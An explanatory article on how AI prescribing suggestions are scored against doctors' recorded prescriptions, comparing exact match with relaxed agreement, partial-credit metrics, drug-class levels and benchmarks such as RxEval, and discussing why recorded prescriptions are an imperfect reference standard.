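# Judging AI prescribing suggestions: exact match with recorded prescriptions and relaxed clinical agreement

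## Recorded prescriptions and how AI suggestions are scored against them

Researchers often judge an AI system's prescribing suggestions by comparing them with what doctors prescribed for the same patients. The method needs only past cases. The system reads about a patient a doctor has already treated, suggests a medicine, and scores a point if the suggestion agrees with the doctor's order. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the two agree. Research papers on AI prescribing report these rates, which have also been used as safety evidence for regulators in Utah's prescription renewal pilot.

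*Exact match* accepts only the prescription in the patient's record. *Relaxed agreement* covers any scoring rule that also accepts some suggestions that differ from the record. For example, the clinical consistency rate in *Retrieval-Augmented Framework for LLM-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Garza, Kotal and colleagues, 2025) accepts a different drug if a sufficiently similar past patient received it.

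### The health record and the prescription

An electronic health record is the digital replacement for a paper chart. According to the US government guide *Electronic Health Records and Their Benefits*, it typically holds a patient's demographic data, medical history, diagnoses, doctors' notes, vital signs, test results, scans, allergies, treatment plans, prescriptions and insurance details. Several clinics and hospitals can add to the same record over many years.

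Some of this information is in fixed fields that a program can find easily, such as age, sex, diagnosis codes, blood pressure and current medicines. The rest is free text typed by a doctor or nurse, and it matters a good deal for prescribing. To build a prescribing test from hospital records in *RxEval*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had to search the notes to extract patients' past illnesses, allergies and the medicines they took at home, because hospitals typically document these nowhere else.

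A prescription has many parts. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Principles of effective prescription writing for pharmacist prescribers* lists the drug's name, its strength and form (a 500 mg tablet, say), the dose, the route into the body, how often the patient takes it, the total quantity and how long the treatment lasts. Two doctors can therefore agree on the drug and still write different prescriptions. The *recorded prescription* is the treating clinician's order as stored in the health record.

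A recorded prescription shows what the doctor ordered, but not whether the patient took it or which other drugs the doctor could just as well have chosen. Prescribers who follow the evidence are, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal, "often left with multiple suitable options", and a local formulary (such as a health board's list of preferred drugs) may then determine the choice based on cost or availability. The journal advises prescribers to write down the alternatives they considered, but the prescription itself doesn't include them.

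### Language models and retrieved cases

A large language model is a program that has learned to produce text from examples, not from rules people wrote about back pain or blood pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers first expose a model to billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal connections when it makes mistakes. At this stage, a language model is trained mostly to predict the next word. Developers then train it further, on narrower material or on people's ratings of its answers, to suit it to particular uses. The user gives the finished model a *prompt*, the text it should respond to, and the model generates a reply.

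A model trained this way has learned a lot of medicine, but it has usually not seen the records of the hospital where it will be used, and it sometimes produces fluent statements that are false. A common remedy for both problems is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their program searched Wikipedia, which they had split into 21 million passages of 100 words each, and added the best-matching passages to the question before a language model wrote the answer. They could update the information available to the system by replacing the collection of passages.

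In medicine, the collection may hold guidelines, research literature or health records, as the review *Generative AI in Medicine and Healthcare* notes. Huh, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE-RAG*, argue that guidelines give advice that is too general for an individual patient. Records of similar patients are more specific because they show what doctors did for people like that patient, but the model may just copy the most common prescription in them, a fault that Huh and colleagues call "majority bias". Chung, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ARMED*, connect reasoning from past patients with case-based reasoning, an approach to computer advice for doctors that reused previous cases and predates language models.

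A past patient record that the system looks up because it resembles the current one is a *retrieved case*. To find such cases the system has to measure resemblance. A separate model, the encoder, converts each patient's description into a long list of numbers, its *embedding*, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness between two lists *a* and *b* is their cosine similarity:

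$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

The similarity between two lists is the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their lengths. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each list has length 5 (the square root of 9 + 16), so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Lists that point in the same direction score 1, and lists at right angles score 0. The score measures how close together the encoder has placed two descriptions, so 0.96 does not mean that two patients are 96% alike medically.

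Garza and colleagues compare the new patient's embedding with those of past cases and keep the closest ones. Their prompt contains an instruction, a summary of the new patient, and the retrieved cases with the treatments those patients received. Chung and colleagues' first search only accepts past hospital admissions with a similarity of at least 0.80. If it finds fewer than two, the system breaks the patient's list of diagnoses into smaller queries and searches again. Chung and colleagues call their cut-offs fixed experimental settings, "without a claim of optimality".

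The retrieved cases show the model what doctors tended to prescribe, often at the same hospital whose prescriptions are used to score it. A system can therefore match more of the recorded prescriptions by following local habits, whether or not those habits are good medicine.

### A retrospective test, step by step

A *retrospective test* uses patients whose treatment decisions have already been made. Antonie, Ionescu and colleagues (2026) ran one at a hospital in Bucharest for *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing*. Their model suggested antibiotics in February 2026 for patients admitted between 2020 and 2024, so no treating doctor saw the suggestions and they could not affect anyone's care.

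Researchers begin by hiding the prescription from the model, but the notes may still reveal it, as when a plan reads "start ibuprofen" or a discharge summary names the drug. Chen and colleagues avoid this by showing the model only what the record held before the order was made. *Evaluating acute image ordering for real-world patient cases*, a study of scans rather than drugs, used admission notes cut by hand to the relevant history and vital signs. Antonie and colleagues gave the model selected items from the first 24 hours in hospital, such as admission lab results and markers of severe illness. They concede that some of those markers may have entered the record after the doctor had started an antibiotic, and this "look-ahead" may make the model look better than it is. Garza and colleagues list discharge summaries and assessment plans among their system's inputs and describe no step that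 removes the chosen drug from them.

A system that retrieves past cases needs a further precaution, since it might otherwise fetch the test patient's own file with the answer in it. Chung and colleagues tested on 1,000 admissions of 376 patients and searched a collection of 461,084 admissions, none of which belonged to those patients. (Their system could also use a patient's own history, but only from earlier admissions.)

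Next the model gets the rest of the record, with the same instructions for every patient. A doctor also sees how a patient walks into the room, and may act on bedside cues that never reach the record, as Antonie and colleagues point out. A mismatch can therefore come from missing information as well as from poor judgement.

Then the researchers collect the suggestion, preferably in a form that a program can score. Free text is hard to score because one drug may have several names, such as acetaminophen in the US and paracetamol in Britain. Antonie and colleagues forced the output into a fixed format tied to a dictionary of antibiotics. Chen and colleagues turned each case into a multiple-choice question, with the real orders and five wrong ones as the options. This avoids the naming problem, but the model no longer has to generate the drug name without options.

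The last step is to compare the suggestion with the *reference standard*, the answer that the test treats as correct, whether or not it was the best treatment. This is usually the recorded prescription, but Antonie and colleagues scored both the doctors' and the model's antibiotic choices against written rules on when a patient's condition warrants certain broad-spectrum drugs. Researchers must also decide how much of the prescription has to match. Chung and colleagues compare drug classes, while Chen and colleagues require the drug, dose and route to match, so a suggestion could pass under one scheme and fail under the other.

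The model's suggestions in such a test do not affect which drugs patients take. If a suggestion differs from the doctor's order, researchers can at best find out how the patient fared on the doctor's choice. The record does not show how the same patient would have fared on the model's choice.

### A man with back pain

Garza and colleagues illustrate their system by prompting it for a pain management plan for a 65-year-old man with osteoarthritis and chronic lower back pain. He rates his pain at 7 out of 10 and has limited mobility. He has no history of opioid use or of gastrointestinal bleeding, which ibuprofen and related painkillers can cause. The prompt also contains two retrieved cases: a 67-year-old man with osteoarthritis and knee pain, and a 63-year-old man with chronic lower back pain who is taking no painkillers. The notes for both recommend acetaminophen, 650 mg every six hours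 as needed, and the model's suggestion for the 65-year-old repeats this word for word.

The published example gives no recorded prescription for this man, so the variations below are invented. Suppose that his doctor prescribed ibuprofen.

An exact match on drug names scores acetaminophen as wrong. A relaxed rule may accept it, either because it and the recorded drug are both non-opioid painkillers or because two similar men received acetaminophen. Which score is right depends on facts about the man that neither method uses.

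Suppose he takes no other medicines, his doctor prescribed ibuprofen out of habit, and other competent clinicians would have considered acetaminophen appropriate for him. Acetaminophen is then an *acceptable alternative*, and exact match has penalised a good suggestion. Chen and colleagues describe the same problem with two heart failure drugs, metoprolol and carvedilol. When either drug would be appropriate, a model that suggests the one the doctor did not order would be "incorrectly penalized".

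The model's suggestion could be dangerous if the man were already taking the maximum daily dose of over-the-counter acetaminophen, and his doctor had turned to ibuprofen because acetaminophen no longer controlled the pain. The suggestion would add up to 2,600 mg a day (four doses of 650 mg) to that maximum, and too much acetaminophen can destroy the liver. A relaxed rule based only on whether similar patients received the drug would still accept this bad suggestion, because the man's age, joints and back would be the same, as would the two retrieved cases. It is also easy to miss that the 63-year-old in the prompt was taking no painkillers when he received acetaminophen.

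Exact match and relaxed rules can both penalise a good alternative or excuse a bad one. If the man had a stomach ulcer that his doctor overlooked, a model that made the same mistake and suggested ibuprofen would score an exact match. A relaxed rule based on precedent will reject a sound drug if no similar patient received it.

A scoring rule that accepts more departures from the recorded prescription tends to penalise fewer good alternatives but excuse more bad ones. Each extra suggestion it accepts adds one case to the agreement rate, whether that suggestion is good or bad, so an evaluator who sees only the rate cannot tell acceptable alternatives from overdoses.

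## Exact match with the recorded prescription

Exact match is the strictest way to score a prescribing suggestion. For a single drug, a case scores 1 if the suggestion is identical to the recorded prescription and 0 if it isn't. The *exact match rate* is the average score over all cases.

A computer treats "Ibuprofen" and "ibuprofen" as different strings, so Chung and colleagues convert all names to lower case and standardise the punctuation and spacing before comparing them. The result also depends on how much of the prescription has to match. Ibuprofen 400 mg and ibuprofen 600 mg match if only the drug is compared, but not if the dose is included.

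### Scoring a list of drugs

Exact match requires the set of drugs the system suggests, *Ŷ*, to be identical to the set in the record, *Y*. In Chung and colleagues' data, the average admission has prescriptions from 12.4 drug classes. For a patient with twelve recorded drugs, a system that gets eleven right and leaves out the twelfth scores 0, the same as a system that gets all twelve wrong.

Researchers therefore usually report some scores that give partial credit:

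$$J=\frac{|Y\cap\hat Y|}{|Y\cup\hat Y|},\qquad P=\frac{|Y\cap\hat Y|}{|\hat Y|},\qquad R=\frac{|Y\cap\hat Y|}{|Y|},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2|Y\cap\hat Y|}{|Y|+|\hat Y|}$$

*Jaccard similarity* (*J*) is the number of drugs on both the suggested and recorded lists divided by the number on either list. *Precision* (*P*) is the share of the suggested drugs that are in the record, and *recall* (*R*) is the share of the recorded drugs that the system suggested. *F1* combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low.

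Chen and colleagues publish a sample question about an invented patient, because their licence doesn't allow them to print real records. A 68-year-old man is in hospital with pneumonia. He also has gout, kidney disease and a penicillin allergy. The correct drugs are levofloxacin, enoxaparin, allopurinol and amlodipine. Suppose a model picks levofloxacin, allopurinol and amlodipine, misses enoxaparin, and adds warfarin and metformin, which he took at home until the hospital stopped them when he arrived.

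| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | the lists differ | 0 |
| Jaccard | 3 shared drugs / 6 on either list | 0.50 |
| Precision | 3 of 5 suggested drugs | 0.60 |
| Recall | 3 of 4 recorded drugs | 0.75 |
| F1 | 2 × 3 / (4 + 5) | 0.67 |

*Exact match within three tries* lets the model submit three complete lists, and the case scores 1 if any of them is identical to the record. If the model's next list dropped warfarin and metformin and added enoxaparin, the case would score 1.

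All of these scores would stay the same if the model had added amoxicillin-clavulanate, which contains a penicillin, instead of warfarin.

For any one patient, F1 equals 2*J*/(1 + *J*), where *J* is the Jaccard score. F1 is higher unless both are 0 or 1, so the same lists look better in a paper that reports F1 than in one that reports Jaccard.

The average of patients' F1 scores can be much lower than the F1 calculated from average precision and average recall. Suppose a system names one correct drug for a patient who received ten, and ten drugs, one of them correct, for a patient who received one. Its average precision and average recall are both 0.55, which would give an F1 of 0.55, but its F1 for each patient is only 0.18. Chung and colleagues average F1 over admissions. Their system has an average precision of 0.4910, recall of 0.6263 and F1 of 0.5103, whereas calculating F1 from the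 average precision and recall would have given 0.55.

A model can inflate its recall by listing more drugs. Zhao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Overprescribing Challenges*, tested language models on hospital patients who had received about 23 drugs each. GPT-4 found 82% of the recorded drugs, but it listed 86 drugs per patient, and only 23% of those were in the record. Llama 3 reached 99.9% recall by listing nearly every drug available. These models are old, but their F1 scores are still useful. Llama 3 scored 0.28, about what a program would get by listing every available drug for every patient, and GPT-4 scored only 0.35.

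A system can also score well on average while failing on uncommon drugs, because few patients receive them. In *Improving Rare Medication Recommendation with Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Large Language Models*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that most existing systems do much worse on rarely prescribed drugs and often fail to suggest them at all. Some of these drugs are for severe diseases with few other treatments.

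### How much detail has to match

Many studies compare drug classes instead of individual drugs. The classes usually come from the World Health Organization's Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical (ATC) system, whose codes get longer as they get more specific. The full code for furosemide, a drug that makes the kidneys excrete more water, is C03CA01. The first letter, C, covers drugs for the heart and blood vessels.

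*CLIBENCH* (Ma, Ye and colleagues, 2024) asked language models which drugs doctors had ordered first for 1,036 hospital admissions in MIMIC-IV, a research database of anonymised records from a Boston hospital. It scored each set of suggestions at four ATC levels. The table gives F1 scores (multiplied by 100) for GPT-4o, then a leading model, and for a small model from Meta.

| ATC level | Furosemide's code at this level | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
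|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C (cardiovascular system) | 77.09 | 79.32 |
| 2 | C03 (diuretics) | 74.45 | 76.74 |
| 3 | C03C (high-ceiling diuretics) | 55.24 | 50.50 |
| 4 | C03CA (sulfonamides) | 47.42 | 40.26 |

GPT-4o's score drops by 30 points even though its suggestions stay the same. The small model is ahead at the two broadest levels and behind at the other two. Even level 4 doesn't identify a single drug, since furosemide and bumetanide share the code C03CA.

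Matching at broad levels is easy because there are only 14 main groups, and the patients in this test averaged 18 prescriptions each. A patient's list will often cover several groups, and a model can get many of them right by naming the common ones. The effect is extreme for lab test orders, which Ma and colleagues also tested. All 21 models scored at least 98.5 at the broadest level, including Flan-T5 XL, which scored 3.58 at the most detailed level.

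Recent papers still mix levels. In *Self-Evolving Dual-Role Deliberation for Medication Recommendation from Clinical Records*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which one copy of a language model proposes drugs and another criticises the proposal. On 100 MIMIC-IV admissions, it had a Jaccard score of 0.3116 for exact drug names and an F1 of 0.7295 for level-3 classes. The abstract prints these two numbers side by side. The system beat the best older system by 1.5% on the Jaccard score and 57.7% on F1, but Jiang and colleagues explain in the body of the paper that these gains aren't comparable.

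The level of detail at which drugs are matched greatly affects the score. A Jaccard score of 0.3116 converts to an F1 of 0.475, and averaging over patients can only lower that F1, so the system's F1 on exact drug names is at most about 0.48. Accepting any drug in the right class raises it to 0.73.

Studies that use the same level can also differ in how many classes they include. Jiang and colleagues use 131 level-3 classes and Chung and colleagues use 390, although both work from MIMIC-IV. *GRAIN* (2026) reports a gain of about 0.05 in both Jaccard and F1 from adding data on active ingredients, but cautions that differences in how researchers prepare MIMIC-IV can easily be as large as that gain. An F1 of 0.73 in one paper and 0.51 in another therefore does not show that the first system prescribes better.

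### RxEval: drug, dose and route

Chen and colleagues built the RxEval test because they considered drug classes too coarse for prescribing. Heparin and enoxaparin, two drugs that prevent blood clots, share a level-3 drug-class code, but only heparin is safe for patients with severe kidney impairment. Dose and route can matter as much as the drug. For example, methotrexate treats rheumatoid arthritis at low doses by mouth and cancer at high doses into a vein.

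Earlier tests also combined all the drugs from a hospital stay into one list, which mixes decisions that have little in common. In MIMIC-IV, the sets of drugs a patient receives at different times during a stay have an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.054.

Each of RxEval's 1,547 questions covers one moment when a doctor ordered drugs. The questions come from 584 MIMIC-IV patients and involve 969 drugs. The model sees the patient's record up to that moment and must pick the doctor's actual orders (two on average) from a list that also contains five wrong options. Each option gives a drug, a dose and a route. Chen and colleagues started with 11,257 candidate moments and excluded those with only routine orders or drugs continued from home.

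Models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series wrote the wrong options. For each drug the doctor ordered, a model wrote out the reasoning that led from the patient's record to the prescription, and a second pass checked each step against the record. A model then ignored or altered one of the steps and chose a drug that would fit the altered reasoning. For example, a patient with pneumonia and a penicillin allergy receives levofloxacin. Without the allergy, amoxicillin-clavulanate would be a natural choice, so it becomes a wrong option. A final check removed options that nothing in the record ruled out, as well as options that were too easy to rule out, such as nitrofurantoin, which doesn't treat pneumonia.

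A licensed physician reviewed 95 of the wrong options, from 19 questions, and judged 92 clearly inappropriate and three debatable. That is a good result, but only one physician did the review, and it covered a little over 1% of the wrong options. Chen and colleagues describe no similar review of the doctors' orders, which count as correct. They dropped a question if the GPT-5 models couldn't justify the doctor's order after several attempts, so the prescriptions hardest to explain from the record are probably missing from the test.

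The table shows eight of the 16 models tested, along with a program that tosses a coin for each option. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Exact match | F1 | Precision | Recall | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.70 | 71.80 | 80.40 | 69.00 | 66.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.90 | 71.90 | 79.20 | 70.30 | 66.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.10 | 77.10 | 76.50 | 84.60 | 69.90 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40.00 | 71.70 | 74.20 | 75.30 | 64.20 |
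| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.10 | 70.60 | 67.10 | 85.80 | 62.20 |
| GPT-4o | 21.70 | 58.90 | 57.90 | 68.30 | 49.50 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.90 | 56.10 | 49.80 | 75.20 | 44.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.36 | 45.18 | 36.72 | 71.48 | 32.20 |
| Coin toss | 1.08 | 31.26 | 26.66 | 50.00 | 21.57 |

The abstract gives 46.10% as the best exact match score. That is the score of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has the best F1, but GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 both have higher exact match scores. Gemini finds more of the correct drugs and adds more wrong ones. GPT-5 picks fewer drugs and is right about more of them. Exact match favours GPT-5 here because a single extra drug spoils an otherwise perfect list. (The GPT-5 models may also have had an advantage on questions that models from the same series helped to write.)

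The scores date from May 2026, and newer models have since replaced the ones at the top of the table. The scores are therefore more useful for showing how the measures behave than for judging what the best models can do now.

The coin toss estimates the *chance level*, the score that a method with no knowledge of the patient would get under the same rule. Llama 3.1 8B scores well above it on F1 but barely above it on exact match. Picking one option at random for every question would give a higher exact match rate than the coin toss, about 9%, because 55% of the questions have only one correct option, usually out of six. Two of the 16 models score below this rate, and four more score only about 10%.

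Showing a model the options without any patient information would give a better estimate of the chance level. Chen and colleagues came close to this with GPT-5 Mini, whose exact match rate was 42.7% with the full record. The rate fell to 33.2% when they removed the patient's history and to 33.4% when they removed the events in hospital. They didn't report a run with both removed.

Exact match also gets harder as the list gets longer. GPT-5 scores 69.2% when one drug is correct and 6.0% when seven or more are. Some of this drop is expected, because every option must be right. If GPT-5 judged each option independently and with the same accuracy, a score of 69.2% on six options would mean it was right about each option 94% of the time, and it would score 48% on twelve options. Its actual score of 6.0% is much lower, so it must also be making more mistakes per option on the long lists. Its low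 recall suggests that it leaves drugs out. Gemini 3 Flash, which tends to add drugs, falls only from 36.7% to 20.0%.

The same model will have a lower exact match rate where patients take more drugs, even if its suggestions for them are just as sensible. An evaluator comparing two hospitals or wards would therefore have to account for the number of drugs their patients take.

### What multiple choice leaves out

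Multiple choice avoids penalising a reasonable alternative, such as carvedilol in place of metoprolol, as long as no such alternative is among the options. In their instructions for writing the wrong options, Chen and colleagues required each one to be clearly wrong for the patient at that moment and forbade "a genuinely acceptable alternative". They also didn't allow an option to be called wrong just because a hospital preferred another drug.

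The drawback is that a doctor who asks an AI system what to prescribe doesn't supply a list that is certain to contain the answer. The list also limits how badly the model can do, because it can't invent a drug or suggest a dangerous combination that isn't among the options. (Some of the options are dangerous enough, and models did choose drugs to which the patient was allergic.)

RxEval also tests doses less than its format suggests. The instructions didn't allow a correct drug to appear again as a wrong option, so a question shouldn't offer the right drug at the wrong dose. In the sample question, all nine options are different drugs. A model could therefore ignore every dose and still get full marks. If it had to write its own prescription, it could fail on the dose alone.

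### Three tries in Ugandan epilepsy clinics

Allowing more than one answer also makes exact match less strict. Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, did this with records of children with epilepsy in Uganda, 332 in Cohort A and 367 in Cohort B. The system read the notes from a clinic visit and earlier visits, then proposed three combinations of anti-seizure drugs from a list of ten. The visit counted as correct if any of the three exactly matched the drugs the doctor prescribed, regardless of dose.

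The Manana system learned local practice from the prescriptions of 50 patients in Cohort A by comparing its suggestions with the doctors' choices and writing rules based on its recurring mistakes. The final version's first suggestion matched the doctor's choice in 70% of cases in Cohort A and 75% in Cohort B. When it could make three suggestions, the rates were 83% and 88%.

The extra tries help most when there are few possible answers. Suppose a program is choosing from ten drugs and is given the number a child takes. If the child takes one, naming three drugs at random will be right 30% of the time. If the child takes two, there are 45 possible pairs, and naming three pairs at random will be right 7% of the time. Manana showed a similar gap at first visits in Cohort A, where it matched 89.7% of single-drug prescriptions and 30.8% of combinations.

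Suggesting the drugs doctors prescribe most often can also produce many exact matches. Rajesh and colleagues built a table of how often doctors in Cohort A prescribed each drug for each type and frequency of seizure. With three tries, the table matched 71.3% of single-drug prescriptions at first visits. In Cohort B, where doctors had different prescribing habits, it matched only 37.7% while Manana still matched 87.3%, so Manana's matches did not come only from repeating the most popular drugs.

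An even simpler strategy for later visits is to repeat the last prescription. Doctors left the drugs unchanged at 85.1% of second and third visits in Cohort A and 76.6% in Cohort B, so a program that copied the previous visit would get those scores with a single try. Manana got 81.7% and 83.5% with three tries. (The main results suggest a higher figure for Cohort A, about 88%.) When the doctor changed the drugs, Manana matched only 39.0% of the new prescriptions in Cohort A and 55.6% in Cohort B. Doctors would most want advice at these visits, but the overall rate mostly reflects visits where the drugs stayed the same.

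Some of the mismatches were probably good suggestions. Two paediatric neurologists reviewed an earlier, simpler system's suggestions for 60 visits by 20 patients. Rajesh and colleagues had mostly chosen patients for whom exact match counted the system as wrong (13 of the 20), but the neurologists still accepted its suggestions in 104 of 120 judgements (87%). They could see the model's reasoning, which may have made them more generous, and some of the visits by those 13 patients may have been matches. Still, such a high acceptance rate would be unlikely if most mismatches were clinically poor suggestions.

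The neurologists also found real errors. The model sometimes treated old medicines as current, or recommended drugs that were hard to get in Uganda. One neurologist noted that doctors there prescribe valproate more often than levetiracetam because the national formulary provides valproate. A system that learned this would have a higher exact match rate and give more useful advice to a clinic with no levetiracetam. Rajesh and colleagues don't treat a match as proof that the drug was the best one for the child.

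### What exact match does well

A computer can check thousands of admissions for exact matches in seconds without an expert, whereas the neurologists had to make 120 judgements to cover 60 visits. Automatic scoring makes it practical to rerun the test whenever a developer changes the model, or to try 16 models on the same questions.

Exact match is also reproducible, because anyone with the same records, suggestions and rules for comparing names will get the same number. Clinical judgement varies more. The two neurologists disagreed at 6 of the 60 visits about whether to accept the model's suggestions.

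Exact match is also hard to loosen after the test. A developer disappointed with the result can't then decide that carvedilol was close enough to metoprolol. Developers can still affect the result through the level of detail, the number of tries and the cases they count. In Cohort A, for instance, Manana's match rate for first suggestions rises from 70% to 90% if only the half of cases where its confidence was highest are counted. But a paper can state each of these choices in a sentence, and a developer who fixes them before the test can't turn a mismatch into a match.

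## How far the recorded prescription can be trusted as the right answer

A good suggestion can differ from the recorded prescription because competent doctors choose differently, because the doctor made a mistake, or because the choice depended on something nobody wrote down. For instance, the doctor may have chosen ibuprofen for the man with back pain because the patient already had a box of it at home. The record doesn't show which of these reasons applies.

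### How much doctors vary

*Characterizing treatment pathways at scale using the OHDSI network* (Hripcsak, Ryan and colleagues, 2016) traced the drugs that newly treated patients received over three years, using 11 databases from four countries with records of 250 million patients. For type 2 diabetes, doctors started with metformin 75% of the time, in line with a US guideline. No drug was dominant for high blood pressure or depression, and the most common antidepressant differed even between databases within the United States.

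Among patients with high blood pressure, 24% received a sequence of drugs that no other patient in any of the databases had received, compared with 11% for depression and 10% for diabetes. These numbers overstate how much doctors disagree, since long sequences can differ in many ways and the patients differed too. But Hripcsak and colleagues suspect that much of the variation reflects trial and error, along with differences in practice that don't benefit patients.

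Giving two doctors the same patient is more informative. Rousseau, Rozenberg and Ravaud (2015), in *Assessing Complex Emergency Management with Clinical Case-Vignettes*, did this with 30 French obstetricians and cases of severe bleeding after childbirth. Each obstetrician read four written cases and chose treatments step by step. Two cases came from the obstetrician's own past patients, with identifying details changed, and two from colleagues' patients. The possible final treatments were a drug, a device that presses on the womb from inside, blocking an artery, removing the womb, and other surgery.

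The obstetricians' final choice matched the treatment in the patient's file in 82% of their own cases but only 48% of their colleagues' cases. Memory is unlikely to explain the gap, because the cases were at least a year old and only one of the 30 obstetricians correctly picked out both of their own cases. About five would have done so by guessing blindly. More likely, the recorded treatment reflects the treating doctor's habits as well as the patient's condition.

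Some of that 48% is luck, because a few treatments are common. If the answers had been unrelated to what the colleagues did, the two would still have agreed 26.5% of the time. A statistic called kappa corrects for this, so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

$$\kappa=\frac{0.483-0.265}{1-0.265}\approx 0.30$$

For the obstetricians' own cases, kappa was 0.75.

### Why a program can outscore a doctor

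Suppose equally competent doctors choose drugs A, B and C for the same kind of patient 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. One doctor's choice is in the record, and a second doctor now sees the same patient. The chance that both choose A is 50% × 50%, or 25%. For B it is 9% and for C it is 4%, so the second doctor matches the record 38% of the time.

A program that always suggests A matches the recorded prescription 50% of the time. It scores 12 points higher on exact match than the doctor, even though the doctor is as competent as the one who wrote the prescription.

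The same thing happens with any other split. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of doctors who choose drug *i*, and *p*<sub>max</sub> is the share who choose the most popular drug, then

$$\sum_i p_i^2\;\le\;p_{\max}\sum_i p_i=p_{\max}$$

The left side is the second doctor's match rate and the right side is the program's. They are equal only if all the drugs in use are equally popular.

In this example, 50% is also the highest score possible for any program that can't tell which doctor wrote the order, because no mixture of A, B and C beats naming A every time. To score higher, a program would have to learn the individual doctor's habits, perhaps from the wording of the notes, and that wouldn't make its advice any better for the patient.

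In *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations* (Williams, Miao and colleagues, 2024), a resident (a doctor still in training) read the history and examination notes from 1,000 emergency visits in San Francisco and decided whether each patient needed antibiotics. The resident's decisions matched the record at 78.2% of visits. The treating doctors had ordered antibiotics at only 172 of the visits, so a program that always answered "no antibiotics" would have matched the record at 82.8%.

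GPT-4-turbo, one of the leading models of its time, reached 83.2% with its best prompts. That is five percentage points higher than the resident, and Williams and colleagues report that the model surpassed the physician on this task. But the model got only four more visits right than answering "no" every time would have. Always answering "no" would identify none of the patients who had received antibiotics, whereas the resident identified 56% of them.

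Williams and colleagues also ran a version with 200 visits, half with antibiotics, so always answering "no" would score only 50%. The resident scored 71%, and GPT-4-turbo scored between 67% and 72% depending on the prompt.

The table sets a second doctor beside a program that always gives the most common answer.

| Decision | Second doctor matches | Most common answer matches |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs A, B and C | 38% | 50% |
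| First drug for type 2 diabetes | 56–63% | 75% |
| Style of treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder | 42% | 60% |
| Antibiotics or none, emergency visits | 78% | 83% |
| Final treatment for severe bleeding after childbirth | 48% | 37% |

The diabetes row applies the formula to the 75% of patients who started on metformin, and the range depends on how the other 25% divides among the remaining drugs. The formula treats all patients as alike, so it underestimates how often a real second doctor would agree with the first. The row on post-traumatic stress disorder uses *Clinician treatment choices for post-traumatic stress disorder*, a survey of psychiatrists in 39 European countries. A statistical model sorted the psychiatrists into four styles of treatment, with shares of 60.1%, 21.0%, 10.6% and 8.4%, but two psychiatrists with the same style could still choose different drugs.

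In the childbirth cases, the obstetricians matched the recorded treatment more often than a program that always proposed the most common one would have, because the women's conditions differed enough to narrow the choice. Colleagues had recorded a hysterectomy for 11 of the women, and the obstetricians proposed one for eight of them. The most common treatment, blocking an artery, accounted for only 22 of the 60 cases. A program that ignores the patient gains most where patients are similar and several drugs would be suitable, as with a first drug for uncomplicated high blood pressure.

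### Mistakes in the record

Some recorded prescriptions are wrong. Page's *Inappropriate prescriptions for antibiotics, glucocorticoids and opioids common at urgent cares* describes a University of Michigan study of 22.4 million urgent care visits. The visits took place between 2018 and 2022, according to HealthDay's *Urgent care visits often linked to inappropriate prescribing* (2025).

Of the patients with acute bronchitis, 15.0% received an antibiotic, which the researchers classed as never appropriate for that diagnosis, and 40.8% received a glucocorticoid (a steroid that reduces inflammation), which they considered generally inappropriate. Clinics also prescribed opioids for 4.0% of sprains and strains and 6.3% of cases of abdominal pain and digestive symptoms.

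A system that never suggested a steroid for bronchitis would follow the researchers' standard but disagree with the recorded steroid decision for about 41% of these patients. The researchers judged each prescription by the diagnoses in insurance databases, so some of those patients may have had a good reason for the drug that the data didn't show, but it is unlikely that all of them did.

Error rates also depend on the setting. Page cites an earlier study that found inappropriate antibiotic prescribing in 16% of urgent care visits, 6% of office visits and 5% of emergency visits. Garza and colleagues say prescribing errors affect up to 7% of hospital patients, but it is unclear whether this figure counts the errors or the resulting injuries, and one of the two studies they cite for it is about outpatients.

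Random prescribing errors have a limited effect on comparisons between systems. If 5% of the orders in a test are unpredictable mistakes, no system is likely to score much above 95%, but all of them lose about the same amount. Bad habits shared by prescribers are a bigger problem because a system can learn them. If a clinic gave steroids to 60% of its bronchitis patients, a program that always suggested steroids would match 60% of the clinic's decisions and one that never did would match 40%, so the worse program would score higher.

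Evaluators can't easily remove mistakes from the record, because doctors often disagree about whether something is a mistake. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), physicians who rated the same care had a kappa of only 0.26 on whether it contained an error. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts. They reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful, so the auditor's measured accuracy depended on which urologist's judgments were treated as correct.

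### Reasons nobody wrote down

A doctor can also choose a drug for a good reason that isn't in the notes, such as the local formulary. Hripcsak and colleagues found that hydrochlorothiazide was the most common first drug for high blood pressure across their databases as a whole, but it didn't appear at all in the British or Japanese data, which they attribute to different formularies. Gliclazide, a diabetes drug, appeared only in the British data, where it was the usual second choice. A model that suggested hydrochlorothiazide for patients in the British database would never match the recorded prescription, however well it had analyzed their records.

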